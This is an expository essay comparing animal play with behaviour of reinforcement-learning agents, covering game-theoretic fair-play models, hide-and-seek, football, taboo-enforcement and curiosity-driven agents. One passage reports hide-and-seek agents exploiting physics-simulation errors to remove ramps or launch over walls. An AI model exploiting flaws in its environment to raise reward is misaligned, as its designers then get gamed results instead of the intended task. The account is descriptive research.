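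In self-handicapping, an animal holds back an advantage, for example by not biting as hard as it can. In role reversal, partners swap positions, so the one on top ends up underneath. Schank, Burghardt and Pellis (2018), in *Toward a Theory of the Evolution of Fair Play*, put the rate of role reversal at around 30 percent even among well-matched young animals. An observer who expected an equal share of wins would therefore miss a lot of play.

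Role reversal alone is weak evidence of play, because two evenly matched animals could also take turns winning a serious fight. It is more convincing when a larger or stronger animal lets a weaker one gain the advantage. Schank and colleagues know of no species in which play lasts without any role reversal or self-handicapping, and others usually stop playing with an animal that is too overbearing.

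A hard bite during play may be an accident of excitement, or the partner may have stopped keeping to the limits. As Schank and colleagues describe it, the bitten animal has to pay attention to what its partner does, remember how recent bouts went and avoid overreacting to a small offence. After a serious one, it may forgive the partner, leave or fight back in earnest. Play fights rarely turn into real fights, and when they do, one partner has usually broken its species' rules for play. The response to a hard bite is therefore especially useful for telling play from fighting. If the biter bows and lets the other animal get on top, and the bout then resumes, both animals have treated the bite as a departure from what they were doing, which they would have no reason to do if they had been fighting all along.

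In *Wild Justice and Fair Play*, Bekoff connects social play with fairness, trust and forgiveness. He has argued that young animals learn to treat others fairly through self-handicapping and role reversal, and that human morality may have grown from such play. This argument offers a possible reason why social play evolved, but an observer can recognise a play bow without accepting it.

### Play as a way to use a surplus

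Play uses energy and exposes young animals to injury, disease and predators. Burghardt's surplus resource theory holds that animals play when they have more food, energy and variety of behaviour than they need. The earliest play would have been a by-product of conditions such as a high metabolism, boredom or conflicting motives, and could later have evolved useful functions through natural selection. The theory fits the observation that play is usually the first behaviour to disappear when conditions get worse.

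*To play or not to play?* (Auerbach, Kanarek and Burghardt, 2015) presents a computer model of this idea. The simulated animals live alone, reproduce asexually and breed once. A fixed supply of food runs down during each generation and returns for the next. At each time step, a hungry animal forages, and its chance of success falls as food gets scarcer. An animal that has eaten enough normally rests. One gene determines whether it can play instead, and another sets how often it plays. Playing uses more energy than resting and carries a greater risk of death. Animals with more energy at the end of the season leave more offspring.

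In one version, play brings no direct benefit. It still spreads through the whole population if food is plentiful, and the animals then play for around 10 percent of the time when they aren't hungry. Animals that play get hungry sooner, so they forage sooner and leave less food for those that rest. Play harms the players but can harm their competitors more, so Auerbach and colleagues compare it to spite. Even this "frivolous" play therefore has a function, though an odd one, since selection keeps it for its effect on the food supply.

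In the other version, play makes the animals better at foraging. Play then spreads faster and takes up more and more time, until the players exhaust the food and their population collapses. Play disappears, and the cycle can start again. Play is therefore less likely to last when it benefits each player. Auerbach and colleagues varied the disadvantages of play and the amount of food, and found that useful play lasted only under a few extreme settings, such as when play used a very large amount of energy. They would not expect the collapse if food were unlimited.

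### Models of fair play

Dugatkin and Bekoff (2003) used game theory to model social play in *Play and the Evolution of Fairness*. An animal can be fair or unfair when young, and fair or unfair as an adult, which gives four strategies. Pairs of animals try to obtain a resource, and their chance of success depends on both animals' strategies. Two animals that are fair at both stages split the resource equally, but an animal that is unfair as an adult takes the larger share from a fair partner.

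A strategy is evolutionarily stable if rare alternatives cannot spread once nearly everyone follows it. Being fair at both stages is stable as long as two animals that do so fare better together than they would with one that plays fairly when young and cheats later. When no single strategy is stable, all four can coexist. Dugatkin and Bekoff conclude that acting fairly at some stage should be more common than never acting fairly.

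Schank and colleagues point out that this result depends on assuming that two fair animals have the best chance of getting the resource. Without that advantage, an equal split can't evolve in the model. Cooperation doesn't require an equal split either. If two hunters bring down an elk together, the one who gets only a quarter of the meat may still do better than by hunting rabbits alone.

In their own model, Schank and colleagues therefore gave fair animals no advantage in finding food. Every adult finds a food parcel of size R with probability p, so its average return is pR per time step. Selfish adults keep what they find, while fair adults in a group pool theirs and divide it equally. The average is the same for both, but the returns of selfish adults differ from one another with a variance of

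p(1 − p)R²

With R = 40 and p = 0.0875, the average is 3.5 units and the variance is 127.75. On a given day, most selfish adults get nothing and a few get 40 units, while fair adults in the same group all get the same amount.

Steady returns matter because of how the animals reproduce. An adult needs 100 units to have an offspring and, in the standard setting, gives the offspring half its store. It must then wait a fixed number of steps before reproducing again. With a delay of 15 steps and an average return of 3.5 units per step, a fair adult gathers about 52 units during the wait, just enough to reproduce again when it ends. A selfish adult needs at least two parcels of 40 in the same period, and its chance of finding them is less than 40 percent. Finding them late delays its next birth, and it gains no extra offspring by finding them early.

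In the model, animals learn to be fair by playing when young. A young animal with the play gene looks for a partner in its group that also has the gene, and each bout carries a small risk of death. An animal that completes five bouts will share as an adult. At the start, 5 percent of the animals have the gene, and mutation can switch it on or off. Schank and colleagues ran 342,720 simulations, varying the size and frequency of food parcels, the delay between births, the share of resources that parents pass on and the danger of play. In control runs, play was just as dangerous, but the animals learned nothing from it.

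When food came in large, rare parcels, the play gene spread well beyond its level in the controls. With parcels of 40 units and a delay of 15 steps, 76 percent of animals carried it, even though play killed about 10 percent of the young. When parcels were small and frequent, at 10 units each, the gene generally spread little more than expected by chance, although it still reached 80 percent of animals at a delay of 15 steps when play killed only 1.9 percent of the young.

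Useful play therefore lasts in this model but leads to collapse in the one by Auerbach and colleagues. The most likely reason is the food supply. Schank and colleagues cap the population at 1,000 adults, and what one animal eats doesn't reduce what others can find. They also leave out adults that take from the shared pool without contributing. Such cheats could reduce the advantage of fairness, unless play also taught animals to avoid or punish them.

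### What the models leave unexplained

All three models predefine play, or the choice between fair and unfair play. In the model by Auerbach and colleagues, a mutation introduces a complete activity called play, which uses energy and carries a risk. They acknowledge that the results could apply to any behaviour with those disadvantages and no function, and that calling it play may seem "a sleight of hand". In the model by Schank and colleagues, a bout of "fair play" contains no bites, signals or role reversals. The program counts each bout, and the player sometimes dies, so any equally risky activity that taught sharing would spread under the same conditions.

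These models can therefore show when play would persist once animals have it, but not how a movement first becomes playful. Surplus resource theory suggests that this happens when spare energy sets off bits of existing behaviour for no immediate purpose, but none of the simulations includes that step. Testing it would require simulating animals that have ordinary movements such as chasing and biting, but no separate action called play, and checking whether well-fed animals begin to combine those movements in incomplete, varied and harmless ways.

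## Reinforcement-learning agents trained to win

Unlike the agents in the evolutionary models, reinforcement-learning agents usually start with basic movements and no ready-made action called play. Anything play-like has to come from combinations of moving, turning and grabbing. In the best-known experiments, however, the designers rewarded agents for winning a contest, so a strategy that looks playful may just be a good way to win. These experiments date from 2018 to 2022, and the researchers were studying tool use, teamwork and social norms rather than play.

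### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) had two teams of simulated agents compete at hide-and-seek. Each round had one to three hiders and one to three seekers, in an arena with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place.

A round lasted 240 steps. For the first 96 steps, the seekers could not move and no agent received a reward. At every later step, each hider received 1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers received the opposite. An agent that strayed too far outside the arena received −10. No part of the reward depended on touching a box or a ramp.

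The agents trained by self-play, and each new strategy on one side gave the other side a new problem. Six strategies appeared in turn. The figure for the last comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the figures for the other five come from Baker and colleagues.

| Strategy | Rounds of training | How it could raise reward |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | From early on | Hiders get out of sight, and seekers keep them in view |
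| Fort building | About 25 million | Hiders lock boxes together or against walls and stay behind them |
| Ramp use | About 100 million | Seekers climb into the fort |
| Ramp defence | About 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the arena before building |
| Box surfing | About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort |
| Surf defence | About 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes they aren't using before they build |

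The hiders did most of their fort building during the first 96 steps, when nothing they did could earn a reward. A fort that kept everyone hidden for the remaining 144 steps would earn each hider 144 points, compared with −144 if a seeker could see at least one of them throughout. Because the discount factor was 0.998, a reward 96 steps away kept about 83 percent of its value, so the hiders still had a strong incentive to learn to build.

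Surf defence is a less obvious case, because the hiders' average reward kept falling after they discovered it. Baker and colleagues think this was because teams of one or two hiders often lacked the time to lock all the boxes. Teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more. Locking boxes could still have helped the hiders while their average reward fell, because the seekers were also improving, and in a zero-sum contest any gain for the seekers is a loss for the hiders. Testing whether it helped would mean comparing hiders that lock the boxes with hiders that don't, against the same seekers.

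The best evidence that the hiders built forts to earn reward comes from variants of the game in which the researchers changed the reward. In one variant, they put food in the middle of the arena, which hiders could eat for extra reward only while all of them were hidden. The hiders then built their forts around the food. In another, each piece of food that a hider ate was replaced by a new piece elsewhere in a central area. Hiders learned to build a fort large enough to enclose the whole area. When the researchers made the area larger still, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for protection. If the agents had been building for the sake of building, there would be no obvious reason for the size and position of their forts to depend so closely on the food.

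### Surfing, running away and trapping

Box surfing was possible because agents could push themselves along even when they weren't on the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and held on to it could move the box while riding it. Surfing raised the seekers' reward by taking them over the hiders' walls, and it appeared only after the hiders had learned to keep ramps away from their forts. It is also easy to see as a stunt. Quanta Magazine reports that the researchers had not expected it, and that the programmers had given the agents wide smiles and bright eyes to match the playful spirit of the game, although each agent was just a sphere in the simulation itself.

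Running endlessly with a box looks even more like play, since the agent carries an object and goes nowhere in particular. Packt Hub, a trade site, cites OpenAI as saying that hiders did this in rare cases when there was no penalty for leaving the arena. According to Baker and colleagues, the hiders were using the box as a shield. A shielded hider could earn 1 point per step as long as no seeker saw it, and a penalty of −10 for going too far would remove that advantage.

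Single hiders also learned to run away behind boxes when the researchers removed the walls and trained them without teammates. These agents developed only two stages of strategy, and they used boxes as moving shields instead of building a fort. The behaviour therefore appeared where hiding was harder, as one would expect if it was a way to hide. A playful animal would be more likely to start running about with a toy when it was safe.

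The agents found other flaws in the simulation. Packt Hub describes hiders that used errors in the contact physics to remove ramps from the arena, and seekers that launched themselves upwards by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle. Both tricks have a clear use in the contest, because removing a ramp deprives the seekers of a way into the fort and a launch can carry a seeker over a wall. Neither report includes a separate measurement of how much reward the tricks added.

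Baker and colleagues also tried a game in which the seekers collected food and the hiders lost 3 points for every piece the seekers took. They expected the hiders to build a large fort over the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation period to push the immobile seekers into a corner and shut them in with long boxes. When there were three hiders, two pushed while the third followed at a distance, then fetched a box without blocking its teammates' way out. Confining the seekers protected the hiders' score by keeping the seekers from collecting food, though it could be mistaken for rough play or bullying.

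In this game, the hiders normally lost a point for staying close to the outer wall after the preparation period, so they had a reason to leave the corner once they had closed the trap. When the researchers removed that penalty, one hider stayed inside with the seekers. That hider's position probably didn't affect the reward as long as the trap held, but standing in a corner hardly counts as play.

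### Why a game of hide-and-seek need not be play

The rats that learned hide-and-seek had some choice about whether to run off and hide, but the simulated agents had none because the program started each round, assigned the roles and reset the arena. Repetition and role changes therefore provide no evidence about whether the agents were inclined to play. The agents also pursued the assigned goal throughout, so by Burghardt's criteria their behaviour was functional in the context in which it occurred.

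A reward for winning also discourages self-handicapping. A seeker that let the only visible hider slip away would receive −1 instead of 1 at the next step, and further training would tend to remove that behaviour. The absence of self-handicapping in these agents therefore results from the reward, and isn't evidence about whether artificial agents could play fairly under other conditions.

People who play football to win are still playing, but they can accept a rule for the sake of the game, which Suits calls the lusory attitude. In the simulation, the program enforced the limits on movement and the agents used every gap they found. They had no reason to treat a flaw in the physics differently from an ordinary way of moving. Their behaviour is evidence of skill at a game, but it doesn't show whether they had any attitude to its rules. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the agents were "so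 far from anything we would consider intelligent or sentient".

### Wrestling and football

Earlier, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, had used competition to produce complicated movement, training agents in a simulated physical world to compete in games such as sumo wrestling and shooting at goal. A wrestler that simply knocks its opponent over and wins has shown no play signal and no restraint, even if the match looks a lot like a play fight between young animals.

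Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, trained agents to play football in teams of two. Each player was a sphere with two fixed arms and a box for a head. It could accelerate, jump and turn, and it could strike the ball with its arms by turning hard enough. A player that seemed to be spinning for fun might therefore have been trying to kick the ball. The researchers switched off collisions between players, which ruled out both fouls and rough-and-tumble play.

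The players first moved at random, then all chased the ball, and later began to coordinate with their teammates. Chasing the ball could have been rewarded even if it looked playful and didn't help the team, because the players were not rewarded only for the match result. They also received shaping rewards, which are small additional rewards for simple individual behaviour that helps early learning. The agents trained in a population of 32, where weaker agents copied the networks and settings of stronger ones, with random changes. These settings included how much each shaping reward counted. Over time, the successful agents came to depend more on match rewards and less on shaping rewards.

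An observer who knew only the score could therefore mistake early ball chasing for behaviour that served no assigned goal. Later in training, a habit that once earned a shaping reward could persist after that reward had shrunk, and someone who read only the final settings would find no reason for it.

Whether a move is useful can also depend on the opponent. Among three teams Liu and colleagues used for evaluation, team A won or drew 59.7 percent of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1 percent against C, and C won or drew 65.3 percent against A, so none was best overall. A manoeuvre that achieves nothing against one team may work well against another, so an experimenter should test it against the full range of opponents the agent met in training.

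### How unrewarded behaviour can survive training

Training doesn't remove everything that fails to raise the reward. Many algorithms deliberately keep some variety in an agent's choices by adding an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. If the policy chooses option i with probability pᵢ, its entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Liu and colleagues trained their players to maximise J + αH, where J is the expected return, H is the entropy of the agent's choices, and α is the weight of the entropy bonus, often called the temperature. Entropy is zero if the agent always does the same thing, and largest if it chooses all options equally often. The bonus discourages an agent from settling too early on the first method that works.

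Consider a single choice among several options, where option i has an expected return of Qᵢ. The best policy maximises

Σ pᵢQᵢ − α Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

with probabilities that add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a tiny amount of probability from one option to another can't bring any gain. Moving it to option i changes the total at a rate of Qᵢ − α ln pᵢ − α, so this quantity must be the same for every option. Rearranging gives

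pᵢ ∝ exp(Qᵢ/α)

The agent therefore prefers better options but still sometimes chooses worse ones, at a rate that depends on how much worse they are relative to α.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door. It can go straight there or take a detour that delays its arrival by ten steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route is worth 1 and the detour is worth 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904, a difference of 0.096. With α = 0.1, the odds of a detour are exp(−0.96) = 0.38 to 1, so the robot takes it about 28 percent of the time. With α = 0.01, the odds are exp(−9.6) to 1, so the robot takes it about 0.007 percent of the time.

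The two robots have the same body, door and reward, yet the first wandered off on more than a quarter of its trips. Apparently idle movement like this may therefore reflect only a number in the training settings, though someone who saw it might well look for a motive.

Settings in published experiments differ enough to affect the result. Baker and colleagues used an entropy weight of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.998. Under the formula, a robot with those values would take the detour about 12 percent of the time, because the higher discount factor reduces the reward lost to a delay. This figure is only an illustration, because Baker and colleagues rescaled their estimates of how good each action was before each update, so their 0.01 isn't a temperature in units of reward. The formula also treats the route as one choice. If the agent collects an entropy bonus at every step, a longer route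 can bring a larger total bonus, which would make the detour more likely.

The temperature does not affect how often agents choose behaviour that is exactly reward-neutral. With a discount factor of 1 and no deadline, both routes are worth the same, and the robot takes each half the time at any α above zero. An experimenter could use this to sort flourishes by retraining the agents at lower and lower temperatures. Flourishes that reduce the return should become rare, and the rest should persist.

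Hiders in a secure fort would be in much the same position. Once no seeker can get in or see them, they earn 1 point per step whether they stand still or circle each other. Baker and colleagues tracked the six stages by measuring how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked, so their statistics wouldn't have shown what a hider did with its own body in a finished fort.

But the entropy bonus favours randomness, and play has some order to it. If a safe hider has five equally good actions at every step and chooses among them at random, it will perform any particular ten-step sequence about once in 9.8 million attempts. The bonus can explain why a hider fidgets, but not why two hiders would keep returning to the same chase, with pauses and changes of role, if each of those moves has equally good alternatives. An engineer would have to rule out other causes, such as an old habit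 that once earned reward and no longer affects it, before treating the chase as a serious candidate for play-like behaviour.

### A taboo on a harmless berry

Games often contain rules that have no use outside the game, so agents that learn to follow a pointless rule might seem closer to play than agents that build forts. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) studied such a rule in a simulated world where agents gather berries, in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps and included eight agents from a population of 12.

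Each berry was worth 4 points, but berries of one of the 24 colours were poisonous. The poison took effect 100 steps after an agent ate one, and from then on each berry earned the agent only 1 point. By then it had usually eaten many other berries, so it was very hard to learn which one had poisoned it. Agents could also fire a "punishing beam", which took 35 points from the target and normally 20 from the agent that fired it.

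The researchers compared three sets of rules. In the first, no berry was taboo. In the second, eating the poisonous berry marked an agent with a colour that the other agents could see but it couldn't. An agent that hit a marked agent with the beam received 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappeared. In the third, eating a second, harmless kind of berry also marked an agent. The researchers call this extra taboo a "silly rule".

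Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. Firing at an unmarked agent lost points for both sides, and agents trained with a taboo stopped doing this first. They then became better at hitting marked agents, and finally began to avoid the forbidden berries. This order makes sense because an agent has little reason to respect a taboo until others can enforce it.

Adding the silly rule at first led to more violations and more punishment because there were twice as many forbidden berries. Later, agents with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one, and they were consistently better at avoiding poison. But their combined reward was higher only in the middle of training. The researchers divided training into ten periods and, after correcting for ten comparisons, found a statistically significant advantage in the third and fourth. One likely reason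 the advantage didn't last is that every successful punishment reduced the group's combined reward by 20 points.

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), the later journal version, attributes the benefit to practice. It argues that skill at enforcing one rule transfers to others, because chasing and hitting a marked agent is the same task whatever it ate, while agents must learn to avoid each colour of forbidden berry separately. The harmless berry gives agents more targets to practise on, and better enforcement then helps everyone learn to avoid the poisonous one.

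*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) had earlier used a formal model to identify another possible benefit of silly rules. In the model, groups with more of these rules achieve higher payoffs if the rules impose no burden. The idea is that members can't easily tell whether their group still enforces its important rules, and frequent violations of silly rules give them more chances to find out.

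The practice explanation resembles Groos's theory of animal play, except that the agents are also rewarded immediately. An agent that hits a marked neighbour gains 15 points at once, nearly as much as it would get from four berries, in addition to the benefit to the group's later learning. Agents also gain by complying, because a forbidden berry is worth 4 points and an agent that is caught loses 35.

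The experiment also does not explain how pointless rules originate, as the researchers acknowledge. They chose the forbidden berries and supplied the marks and the reward for enforcement. From raw pixels and points, the agents learned to move, recognise a mark, aim at it and avoid certain colours. None of this required them to agree on a rule or see it as one.

Behaviour that brings no reward can be mistaken for play. In some populations with only the important taboo, agents that had learned to spare unmarked neighbours began to fire at them again. Each shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35. An observer who didn't know the agents' history might take this for a play fight. Köster and colleagues compare it to the instabilities common in this kind of training. Populations with the silly rule didn't relapse, perhaps because they had more practice telling the two kinds of target apart.

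The designers could test whether the agents would uphold the taboo as a rule of their own by removing the reward for enforcement and continuing training. Each shot would then lose the shooter 20 points and earn nothing, so the agents would probably stop firing. They could eat the harmless berry for 4 points without being punished, and would have no reason to avoid it.

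## Agents rewarded for curiosity, influence or freedom of action

In reinforcement learning, a designer can replace wins and points with a reward for something about the agent's own situation, such as how badly it predicted what just happened or how many courses of action are still open to it. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, define an extrinsic reward as one that depends only on the state and the action. A goal in football, for example, counts the same the thousandth time as the first. An intrinsic reward can change as the agent learns, as a reward for surprise does.

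Agents with intrinsic rewards often look much more playful than agents that build forts to win, and some researchers call them playful. But these agents also receive a reward for what they do, so it matters exactly what each reward measures.

### Prediction error and learning progress

A curious agent usually has a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next. The simplest curiosity reward is the size of the model's mistake:

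r = ‖o − ô‖²

Here, o is what the agent observes and ô is what the model predicted. Suppose the agent pushes a ball and the model predicts that it will stop 3 metres away. It stops at 5 metres, so the reward is 4. After some practice the model predicts 4.9 metres, and the same push earns only 0.01, which gives the agent a reason to try something else.

If we now add a screen that shows 0 or 1 at random, the best possible prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5. Every look at the screen therefore gives the agent a reward of 0.25, however long it watches. This is 25 times the reward it now gets from the ball, so the agent will tend to end up in front of the screen. Researchers call this the white-noise or noisy-TV problem.

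Learning progress avoids it by rewarding improvement:

r = L(old) − L(new)

L(old) is the error that an earlier version of the world model makes on an experience, and L(new) is the error of the current version. If practice with the ball reduces the error from 4 to 1, the agent's reward is 3. A further reduction to 0.25 gives a reward of 0.75, and the reward then falls to zero. The screen gives very little reward. If the model begins by guessing 0.9, its average error is 0.41. Learning to guess 0.5 reduces that to 0.25, for a reward of 0.16. After that, the old and new versions have the same average error, so the reward is zero.

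Agents repeat activities for different reasons under these two rewards. An agent rewarded for learning progress should drop an activity once it has learned all it can, so if it continues for much longer, something else must be causing the repetition. An agent rewarded for prediction error may repeat an activity forever because it can't learn to predict it.

### A curious agent with objects

Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, used prediction error to motivate an agent in a simulated room 10 metres square. The agent was a sphere with a camera. It could turn, move about, and push or twist any object in view and within 2 metres. The room held one or two objects from a set of 16 shapes, such as cones and pyramids. In the main version, the world model used images from before and after an action to predict what the action had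 been.

A second network, the self-model, predicted how large the world model's errors would be over the next few steps for each possible action. The "self-awareness" in the title refers only to these predictions. The agent chose each action with a probability proportional to exp(kσ), where σ is the total predicted error and k is a constant. With k = 1, an action with a predicted error of 3 would be about 7.4 times as likely as one with a predicted error of 1.

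At first the agent mostly moved itself around, and the world model's error fell as the model learned how the agent's movements changed the view. The error rose again when the agent started interacting with the objects. The agent eventually interacted with an object in about 61 percent of frames, compared with 0.4 percent for a random agent. When there were two objects and the self-model predicted 40 steps ahead, the agent also gathered them and acted on both together. It did not do this when the self-model predicted only 5 steps ahead.

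Haber and colleagues call any moment when an object is within reach a "play state". The label would cover an agent pinning a cone to the floor as well as one tossing it about, and pinning is a real possibility. An object pressed straight down doesn't move, however hard the agent presses, so the force can't be worked out from the images. The world model would keep getting the force wrong, which would make pinning as attractive to the agent as the noisy screen.

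One control experiment adds to this worry. The researchers froze the world model's image-processing layers at random settings but let the agent keep seeking errors. It still spent 48 percent of frames with objects, but identified the forces it had applied only 33 percent of the time. So an agent can handle objects a great deal while learning little about them. The full agent did learn something, since it identified forces 51 percent of the time on a difficult test set, against 42 percent for an agent whose model trained normally on random actions. The full agent's handling of objects was probably a mix of useful exploration and fixation, and the percentage of "play" frames doesn't separate the two.

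### A curious infant and a scripted caregiver

*Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents* (Doyle, Shader and colleagues, 2023) describes a curious agent, a virtual infant with two jointed arms, that shares a room with a caregiver and two balls. If the infant points at something for five time steps, the caregiver starts a routine. Pointing at the caregiver starts hide-and-seek, in which the caregiver moves behind the infant, waits for the infant to look at it, and moves again. Pointing at the pink ball makes the caregiver roll it to the infant, and pointing at the green ball makes the caregiver throw it around the room and fetch it.

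The researchers trained infants for 20 million steps with different intrinsic rewards, with three runs per reward. Besides prediction error and learning progress, they tried a novelty reward and a reward for disagreement, which measures how much ten separate world models differ in their predictions. They used two versions of learning progress. One compares the current model with the model from a fixed number of steps earlier, and the other with a slowly updated average of past models. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the infant started each routine.

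| Reward | Hide-and-seek | Rolling | Throwing | Any routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 30 | 9 | 0 | 39 |
| Prediction error | 7 | 64 | 2 | 73 |
| Disagreement | 38 | 35 | 14 | 87 |
| Novelty | 15 | 53 | 23 | 91 |
| Learning progress, fixed delay | 23 | 14 | 4 | 42 |
| Learning progress, average | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 |

The hide-and-seek column is weak evidence that curiosity leads to social games, because random movement started the routine in 30 percent of episodes and only one of the rewards did better. The throwing column is stronger evidence, because the randomly moving infant almost never started that routine.

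Simulated infants rewarded for prediction error spent most of the rolling routine hitting the ball back and forth between their arms. An observer would perhaps call this play more readily than anything else in the experiment. Doyle and colleagues identify it as the white-noise problem: the model never learned to predict the ball well, so hitting it kept earning reward. The bumblebees also kept rolling balls without getting any faster at it, and their lack of improvement helped to rule out foraging. In an AI agent, the same pattern could come from a world model that has stopped improving.

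In theory, rewarding learning progress prevents fixation on noise, but the infants given this reward did not become more playful. One version of the reward led to barely more routines than random movement, and the other led to far fewer. The reward that best avoids this fixation may therefore produce less play-like behaviour, at least in this room.

A second experiment used the disagreement reward and varied how often the caregiver responded to pointing, from 1 or 5 percent of episodes in some runs to 95 or 99 percent in others. Infants with an unresponsive caregiver concentrated on exploring their own bodies. With a responsive caregiver, the balls and the caregiver were the hardest things to predict, and the infants' models became much better at predicting them. The caregiver therefore affected both what the infants did and what they learned. The runs with low response rates come close to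 a solo control, because the infant is nearly alone when the caregiver almost never responds.

The result fits a remark in *Deep Curiosity Loops in Social Environments* (2018) that studies of curious agents differ less in their algorithms than in their environments. But in the study by Doyle and colleagues, the programmers had written the games into the environment as routines, and the caregiver did not learn. An infant that happened to look over its shoulder would keep "hide-and-seek" going without knowing it was a game.

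### Empowerment and the entropy of future paths

Empowerment rewards an agent for being in a position to affect its future. It measures how much information the agent's next few actions carry about the state they lead to:

E(s) = max I(A; S′)

Here A is a sequence of actions starting from state s, S′ is the resulting state, and I is their mutual information, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. An agent in the middle of a floor that can step in four directions or stay put has five possible destinations, so its empowerment over one step is ln 5 ≈ 1.61. In a corner it has three, so its empowerment is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Where the resulting state is random whatever the agent does, empowerment is zero, so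 an agent rewarded for empowerment has no reason to seek out noise.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose a different reward, which they call the maximum occupancy principle. The agent tries to maximise the variety of its future actions and, if the designer wishes, of the states that follow:

V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( αH(A|sₜ) + βH(S′|sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

V(s) is the value of being in state s, E is the average over possible futures, and γ is the discount factor. The first H is the entropy of the agent's choice of action, and the second is the entropy of what happens after the action. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts. This entropy is the agent's only reward, whereas in ordinary training an entropy bonus supplements an external reward.

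Suppose γ = 0.9, α = 1 and β = 0. An agent that can always choose freely among nine actions gains ln 9 = 2.20 per step, for a discounted total of about 22. If it will starve after three steps, the total is only 2.20 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 5.95, because a dead agent has no choices left. The agent therefore has a reason to eat, even though eating itself earns no reward.

With β = 0 and predictable movements, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(γV(s′)/α), where s′ is the state it leads to. The robot on its way to the door followed the same rule, but here an option's value is the freedom it leaves the agent. If one action leads to food and a future with a value of 22, and the other eight lead straight to death, the first is nearly 400 million times as likely as any of the others. A reward for variety can therefore produce behaviour with almost no variety when the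 agent's survival depends on which action it takes.

### Teasing a cat, and dancing

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this reward in several simulated worlds. In one, a cat tends to move towards a mouse and kills it on contact. The mouse can move around an obstacle, eat at a single food source, and hide in a home that the cat can't enter. The mouse often approaches the cat, then runs around the obstacle, drawing the cat away from the food. It runs clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. The researchers also trained a second mouse that received 1 point for every step it stayed alive, and added enough random actions to give it the same average lifespan as the first. The second mouse ran clockwise about 90 percent of the time.

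The mouse's behaviour, which the researchers call hide-and-seek and teasing, is a poor candidate for play by Burghardt's criteria, because the cat is a deadly threat and leading it away gives the mouse access to food. The only remaining sign of play is the variety in the mouse's movements, and running in either direction at random is not enough to make a game.

Another experiment used a cart with a pole hinged to it. The run ends if the pole tilts by more than 36 degrees or the cart reaches the edge. An agent rewarded for survival keeps the pole almost upright. The agent rewarded for variety keeps swinging it from side to side, "as if it were dancing". This agent has five possible pushes, and its reward is highest, at ln 5 = 1.61, when all five are equally likely. It therefore pushes as randomly as it can without ending the run, so the swinging may come more from the mechanics of the pole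 than from any pattern in the pushes.

The empowered agents looked less playful. On the cart, they stayed close to upright because small pushes there have large, predictable effects. In a four-room building with food, they moved back and forth between the middle of a room and the food source, whereas the agent rewarded for variety visited all four rooms.

A four-legged robot resembles animals at play more closely. Without any external reward, it learned to steady itself and walk, and sometimes jumped or spun round. When the researchers gave it an energy store that could run out and put food some distance away, it went straight to the food and made random excursions only after eating. Burghardt's last criterion requires this kind of timing, and surplus resource theory predicts it. But a fed animal switches to a different activity when it plays, whereas the robot is always rewarded for variety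 and holds back when hungry only because variety is then too dangerous.

State entropy can bring back the attraction to noise. When one room in the building moved the agent around at random, agents with a larger β spent more time in that room. A higher γ could counteract this, since an agent that can't control its movements can't count on reaching food later. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends the principle to agents that cannot observe everything and must act on beliefs. These agents also switch between seeking food and exploring, depending on their energy and beliefs.

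Another creature's movements can also count towards the reward. In another of the 2022 experiments, an agent could open and close a fence that confined a pet, and the pet's position was part of the state. The fence was open about half the time with β = 0 and nearly all the time with β = 1, which the researchers describe as a basic form of altruism. But the pet moved at random and only its unpredictability counted, so a randomly moving object could have had much the same effect.

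### Robots with no reward

Some lively behaviour requires no reward at all. Der and Martius (2015), in *A novel plasticity rule can explain the development of sensorimotor intelligence*, connected a simulated robot's sensors directly to its motors through a single layer of artificial neurons. The strength C of each connection changes according to

τ dC/dt = (dy*/dt)(dx/dt) − C

Here dx/dt is how fast a sensor reading is changing, and dy*/dt is the change in the motor command that would account for the latest movement, according to a simple model of the body. The constant τ sets how quickly connections change. If the sensor changes at a rate of 2 and the inferred command at 0.5, the connection drifts towards their product, 1. If nothing moves, the connection fades towards 0. A separate gain setting amplifies small disturbances enough to keep the robot moving.

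A humanoid robot with 18 motors fell from just above the floor onto its feet and arms. The impact bent its joints slightly, which produced the first small movements. These grew into hip swaying and, after a long series of other patterns, into crawling. When the researchers weakened its arms, it crawled closer to the ground. The process involved no random numbers. Der and Martius point out that an onlooker would think the robot was exploring on purpose.

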